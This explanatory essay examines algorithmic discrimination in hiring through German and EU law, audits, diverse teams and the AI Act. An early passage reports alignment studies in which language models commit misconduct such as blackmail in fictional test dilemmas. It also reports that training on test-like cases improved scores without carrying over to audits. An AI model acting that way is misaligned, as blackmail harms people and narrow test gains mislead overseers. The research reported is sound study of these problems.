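Beck and colleagues claim that learning systems can only reproduce how things are, which is hard to reconcile with their proposal to make fairness a training goal. A developer who penalises a program for unequal error rates gives it a norm that the data does not contain.

Developers now also train language models on written principles. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the AI company Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its model Claude in January 2026. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, the document is 20,000 words long and the company uses it directly in training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested a related method. They trained models on documents discussing different sets of principles, then trained them all on the same examples.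 The models could end up with different values depending on the principles.

It is less clear how well such training carries over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misconduct in a test with fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

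These experiments mostly concern misconduct such as blackmail, so they reveal little about whether a model would rank job applicants fairly. But they do suggest that "only reproduce" is too strong. Beck and colleagues' practical conclusion still holds, because people have to write the principles and decide whose idea of justice to include.

### Diverse teams

In their 2019 white paper, Beck and colleagues say that neither individual programmers nor teams of them should decide alone which distinctions are appropriate. They fear that programmers might adopt society's prejudices without noticing, or put technical feasibility first, and they want social institutions to take on this task. The paper does not call for diverse teams, and a more diverse team would not meet its demand, since developers would still be deciding for everyone else.

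The Ethics Briefing and Ammicht Quinn both propose diverse teams. Heesen and colleagues want developers with different perspectives and experiences, and ask companies to involve the people affected by a system in both its development and its use. The platform has also called for including people with impairments from the research stage onwards. Early involvement makes sense because a problem may be too expensive to fix once a team has chosen its sensors or training data.

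In her Plattform Lernende Systeme interview, Ammicht Quinn recalls that programming was women's work in the 1950s and 1960s, when it had little prestige. One argument for this at the time was that women could design knitting patterns. She concludes that the shortage of women in the field today has social causes and has little to do with talent. She considers diversity in development departments an important tool against discrimination, "but not the only one". She also wants professional ethics for computer scientists, public controls and accessible ways to appeal. She says that society has to change before forecasts can rely on fair data.

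In their experiment, Cowgill and colleagues also tested whether programmers' own characteristics affected how biased their programs were. They had each program assess pairs of candidates who differed only in gender and compared its predictions with people's real mathematics scores. They found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs. Engineers who showed less implicit bias about gender and careers in a psychological test did no better.

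They did find that two men's prediction errors were more likely to resemble each other than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave more accurate results. If one program rates a candidate ten points too high and another rates her ten points too low, the average is right. But averaging does not remove an error both programs share. If both rate women five points too low because they learned from the same data, the average is also five points too low. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that mixed teams improve accuracy than that they reduce discrimination.

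This single experiment is a limited test of the platform's proposal. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so it could easily have missed a difference between ethnic groups. The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. This meant nobody could point out in a meeting that the data left out certain people, or object to the task itself. A diverse team might well make the most difference in such discussions.

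In the same experiment, a simple reminder about bias made the programs more accurate, but mainly by making their errors less erratic, not by reducing bias. Technical guidance reduced bias among engineers who understood and followed it. Most did not, and overall the engineers given guidance produced worse programs than those given only the reminder.

Ammicht Quinn also argues that women should take part in AI development as much as men because it shapes society. That would be a reason to recruit more women even if their programs were as biased as men's.

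## Audits, liability and legal protection

Diverse teams and tests before release can miss discrimination. Beck and colleagues therefore want people outside the company to check learning systems, and makers or operators to take responsibility for discrimination that appears later. When they wrote in 2019, the EU had no law specifically on AI. The AI Act now requires some of what they proposed, although its main duties for systems such as hiring software only start in December 2027.

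### An independent body

Beck and colleagues suggest an independent body that would act on behalf of people who may face discrimination, because they are often socially disadvantaged and find it hard to enforce their rights alone. The body would start by using clearly defined tools and principles to judge whether a system's results, and any explanations it generates, are plausible. For a hiring program, it could compare the ratings of similarly qualified women and men, then check whether the program's explanations account for the difference.

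Systems change quickly, so an auditing body that checked only their outputs would always lag behind. Beck and colleagues would therefore also let outsiders examine the training data and methods, and would keep improving the test cases. New test cases also help because a developer who knows the old ones can tune a program to pass them.

Opacity is a harder problem. A deep learning program adjusts the weights of a large network of connections using so much data that a person can hardly trace how it reached a result. Simpler methods, such as the Austrian job-centre formula, are often easy to interpret.

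Companies may also treat their algorithms as trade secrets. Beck and colleagues don't want to abolish this protection, because they think it matters for technical progress. They suggest that an independent institution could decide how much a company has to disclose, and to whom. An inspector might, for example, see the training data in confidence and publish only the findings.

The last obstacle Plattform Lernende Systeme names is that machine learning captures correlations without causes, which makes outside review harder. This is only partly true. An inspector can change one detail of a job application, such as the first name, to see whether the program responds to it, but this doesn't show whether the response is justified. If the program marks applicants down for career breaks, the inspector still needs evidence about whether people who have had them do the job less well.

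Beck and colleagues describe the body both as a representative of affected citizens and as a neutral third party. These roles are in tension because a representative should press a complainant's case, while an inspector should be equally ready to clear the company. Giving the roles to separate institutions would probably be better.

### Who decides which distinctions are acceptable

An inspector needs a standard, and someone has to choose it, including which fairness measure takes priority when several conflict. Beck and colleagues don't want programmers to decide this alone. They also oppose leaving the choice unmade, because systems would then reproduce the discrimination in their data. They want institutions with a legitimate mandate to decide on distinctions as they arise. They leave it to public debate whether existing institutions could do this, and at what level.

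Courts and parliaments already make some of these decisions. *Automatisch benachteiligt*, a legal opinion by Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh (2023) for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, gives insurance as an example. German law lets private insurers vary contracts on the basis of actuarial data, but since a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice they may never vary them by sex, even if the statistics are accurate. Beck and colleagues' solidarity argument supports this kind of limit.

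But a court decides only when somebody sues, and a parliament may take years to act. A learning system can produce new correlations every time someone retrains it. This is a good reason for a permanent body, but if that body could forbid distinctions, parliament would need to set clear limits on its power.

### Responsibility after release

Because some discrimination appears only once a system is in use, Beck and colleagues want makers or operators to keep monitoring their systems even if an independent body exists. If discrimination emerges, they would have to fix the system or pay for the damage. Staff who use such systems in companies and public offices would also need regular training.

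The phrase "makers or operators" leaves open which of the two is responsible. Suppose a software firm sells a hiring program and an employer trains it on its own past applications. The firm may never see the data, and the employer may not understand the program, so each can blame the other. Beck and colleagues recognise that it is unclear who is responsible for choosing the data and for monitoring, and who is liable later, but they don't propose how to divide these responsibilities. One solution would be to let an applicant who faces discrimination claim from the employer, who could then try to recover the money from the software firm.

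In the Ethics Briefing, Heesen and colleagues ask developers and suppliers to keep records of a system's development and training data, so that others can trace the system's decisions later. Without such records, it may be impossible to determine who caused a problem.

### Certificates and complaints

Heesen and colleagues want developers to have an external body classify and certify their systems. Lawmakers would decide which systems need a certificate in which settings, and set non-discrimination standards that auditors could check. The greater the risk, the more weight ethical principles should have during development. In her Plattform Lernende Systeme interview, Ammicht Quinn also calls for audits and certificates, with controls by public authorities for especially important uses, such as those in medicine or the judiciary.

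A certificate, like other checks before release, can soon be out of date if the system keeps learning or an employer retrains it. Certification therefore works best alongside monitoring and a way for people to report problems.

Heesen and colleagues want suppliers and users of AI to set up channels for complaints and train staff to handle them. Lawmakers could add public complaints bodies, modelled on data protection law and on Germany's law about illegal content on social networks. Heesen and colleagues also want the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency reorganised for AI, but they don't specify what new powers it should have.

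Some of Plattform Lernende Systeme's advice to affected people is less convincing. The platform suggests that, where possible, they withhold data that could lead to discrimination or avoid discriminatory systems. But a job applicant can hardly leave out her work history, and she can't avoid a program if she doesn't know the employer uses it.

Beck and colleagues say that affected people shouldn't have to become AI experts, and that the state should inform them of their rights and keep the cost of going to court as low as possible. They add that people should perhaps also be able to insure themselves against discrimination by learning systems. This idea fits badly with their argument about insurance, because an insurer that predicted the risk accurately would charge the most to the people most likely to face discrimination. Heesen and colleagues propose insurance for damage caused by AI systems.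 If the companies using the systems paid for it, the cost would fall on those who can reduce the risk.

### Article 3 and the AGG

The white paper discusses Article 3 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, but doesn't mention the AGG, Germany's General Equal Treatment Act. The omission is surprising because the paper's first example is a private company's hiring program, and Article 3 mainly binds the state.

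Article 3 requires the state to treat like cases alike and unlike cases differently, much as the white paper's definition does. It also forbids disadvantages based on listed traits, including sex, origin, faith, political opinion and disability. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh explain that it binds private parties only in special situations, such as when an organiser opens a major event to the public and then excludes someone. Article 3 would be central if a German job centre used a forecast like the Austrian one.

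The AGG covers employment and many private contracts, including insurance and everyday transactions that a business offers to the general public. It protects people from discrimination based on race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity. It forbids both direct discrimination, such as marking down an application because it comes from a woman, and indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule particularly disadvantages a protected group. Preferring applicants with unbroken employment can be indirect discrimination, since women interrupt their careers more often for pregnancy and parental leave.

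Beck and colleagues ask how to judge a discriminatory output when nobody can find discriminatory input. For the protected traits, the law on indirect discrimination largely answers this question, because a claim can rest on a rule's effect. The employer then has to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary.

The AGG's list of protected grounds is closed, however. It doesn't include social background or nationality, and it doesn't protect groups that exist only in data. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh propose adding "relationships" as a protected ground, to cover the connections through which software assigns people to groups. This would come closer to protecting Matzner's "data suspects", but courts would have to decide which of the many statistical connections qualify.

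### One rejected applicant

Suppose a woman receives a standard job rejection after the employer's program, like the one in the white paper's hiring example, marked her down because of her sex. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh describe the obstacles she would have faced under the AGG in 2023.

She has to find out that a program was involved, and the AGG doesn't require the employer to tell her. She also has only two months to make a claim, usually counted from when she learns of the disadvantage. In that time she has to understand her rights, look for evidence and decide whether to pursue the case.

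Then she has to prove that the employer treated her less favourably than a comparable person of another sex. She also has to show that her sex was the reason, but Section 22 of the AGG requires her to prove only facts that make this sufficiently probable. If she does, the employer has to prove that there was no such discrimination.

In an ordinary case, a job advertisement addressed only to men could be enough evidence of possible discrimination. A program that screens applicants may leave no comparable clue. Suppose it rejects 90% of women and 80% of equally qualified men. Women are then half as likely as men to get through, but an applicant sees only her own rejection, which would have been likely for a man too. The employer has everyone's results and could calculate the gap in minutes.

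She can ask the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency for help. If she wants an amicable settlement and consents, the agency can ask the employer for a statement about how the program works, but a private employer doesn't have to answer. The agency can't support her in court. Anti-discrimination associations can assist her there but can't bring the claim in her place.

If the burden of proof shifts, the employer may try to justify the program. To justify direct discrimination, the employer has to show that the trait is an essential and decisive requirement of the job, not just that it correlates with productivity. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh imagine data in which applicants who pay church tax are more productive. An employer still couldn't prefer them for that reason alone.

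Even a strong case may not be worth bringing. If she wouldn't have got the job even without discrimination, the AGG limits compensation for non-financial harm to three months' pay, or €10,500 on a monthly salary of €3,500. If she has a 10% chance of winning the full amount, the claim is worth €1,050 on average, which may be less than her lawyer's fees. In the first instance of German labour courts, each side pays its own lawyer even if it wins. A judgment in her favour would also bind only her and the employer, so other rejected women would have to sue separately.

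Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh recommend shifting the burden of proof once a claimant shows that the employer used an automated decision system. They argue that because the employer chose the system, it should bear the risk of not understanding it. This rule would have greatly helped the applicant. However, an employer using a fair but opaque program could lose a case that one relying on a recruiter's equally opaque intuition would win. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh discuss softening the rule for systems that meet a best-practice standard, perhaps confirmed by independent certification, but warn that this would create other risks.

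They also want the agency to have the power to investigate and sue, and the AGG to apply to developers. The agency commissioned the opinion and would gain from these proposals, but the applicant's difficulties support them. EU directives from 2024 similarly require member states to ensure by June 2026 that equality bodies have access to information and a role in court proceedings.

### What the AI Act adds

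The AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. Providers of such software must examine their data for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination, and take measures against them. The 2021 draft required the data to be representative, free of errors and complete, while the final version requires it to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. This is more realistic, but gives providers more room to argue that flawed data was good enough.

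Before sale, the provider has to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of hiring software do this themselves, without an outside certifier. This falls short of the external checks that both Beck and colleagues and Heesen and colleagues propose. Of Ammicht Quinn's two examples, medical software often needs an outside assessment under EU medical device rules, while providers of high-risk systems for courts can generally assess their own.

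After sale, the provider has to monitor the system and correct it if it breaks the rules, and the employer has to monitor how it performs. This is close to the white paper's demand for monitoring and repair. The Act provides for fines but not for damages, so the applicant would still have to seek compensation under other laws, such as the AGG. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, but they don't create liability for discrimination alone.

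Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation about high-risk systems and request a technical test if the documents aren't enough. Lütz (2024), in *Regulierung von KI*, named the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency as an example of a body that could use a similar power under an earlier draft of the Act. Under the final Act, each government lists the qualifying bodies. The German government's draft implementing law gave the leading role in general supervision to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy networks. Separate institutions would therefore inspect systems and advise victims, which avoids the conflict in the white paper's design.

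Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for giving affected people no rights of their own. The final Act partly addresses this. Employers must tell applicants when a high-risk system is used to make or support decisions about them. Applicants can complain to the supervisory authority, and if a decision seriously affects them, they can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

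These provisions would help the applicant get started, but probably not yet. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk duties follow in August 2028. The duty to disclose certain AI interactions has applied since August 2026, so she might learn that she is talking to a chatbot, but not that a program sorted her application in the background.

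Data protection law can already help if software effectively made the decision. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit score, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an understandable account of how a company used their data to reach the result. If the company invokes trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to a court or authority, which weighs both sides' interests. Beck and colleagues suggested a very similar solution.

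In March 2026, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a non-binding recommendation on equality and AI. The Council's *Begründung zur Empfehlung CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) explains the recommendation and covers discrimination through proxy variables and discrimination on several grounds at once. An auditor who compares women with men, and then Black with white applicants, can miss a disadvantage for Black women if the program favours Black men and white women. Like Beck and colleagues, the Council thinks technical solutions alone are not enough.

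### Too little protection or too much regulation

Memba Aguado (2026), in *Objektive Künstliche Intelligenz als Mythos*, argues that the law still gives no effective protection against algorithmic discrimination. She says people lack information about the systems, and that the AGG has no specific rules for digital discrimination. She also faults the AI Act for not enabling preventive measures. This criticism goes too far, since the Act's data checks and provider assessment come before sale. Her criticism is stronger for state action, where she wants broader anti-discrimination law. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a system linked dual nationality with fraud, and the authorities demanded repayments from about 20,000 families.

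Beck and colleagues end their proposals with a warning against over-regulation, but they don't explain at what point regulation becomes excessive. Raposo (2026) argues more directly in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only gained time.

The European Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). A supplier that sells one hiring program to 100 employers could recover this by charging each about €240 to €400 more, while a small firm with a single customer would have to charge that customer the whole amount. Strict rules can therefore favour large suppliers, which would work against the varied market that Heesen and colleagues want. The 2026 amendment simplifies the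 duties of smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

Postponing the duties is a poor compromise between these positions. It gives firms more time but, as Mills notes, doesn't reduce the eventual cost, and it leaves applicants without the new protections in the meantime. Some measures also cost employers very little, such as telling applicants that a program helped assess them. Without that information, applicants may never know there is anything to challenge.
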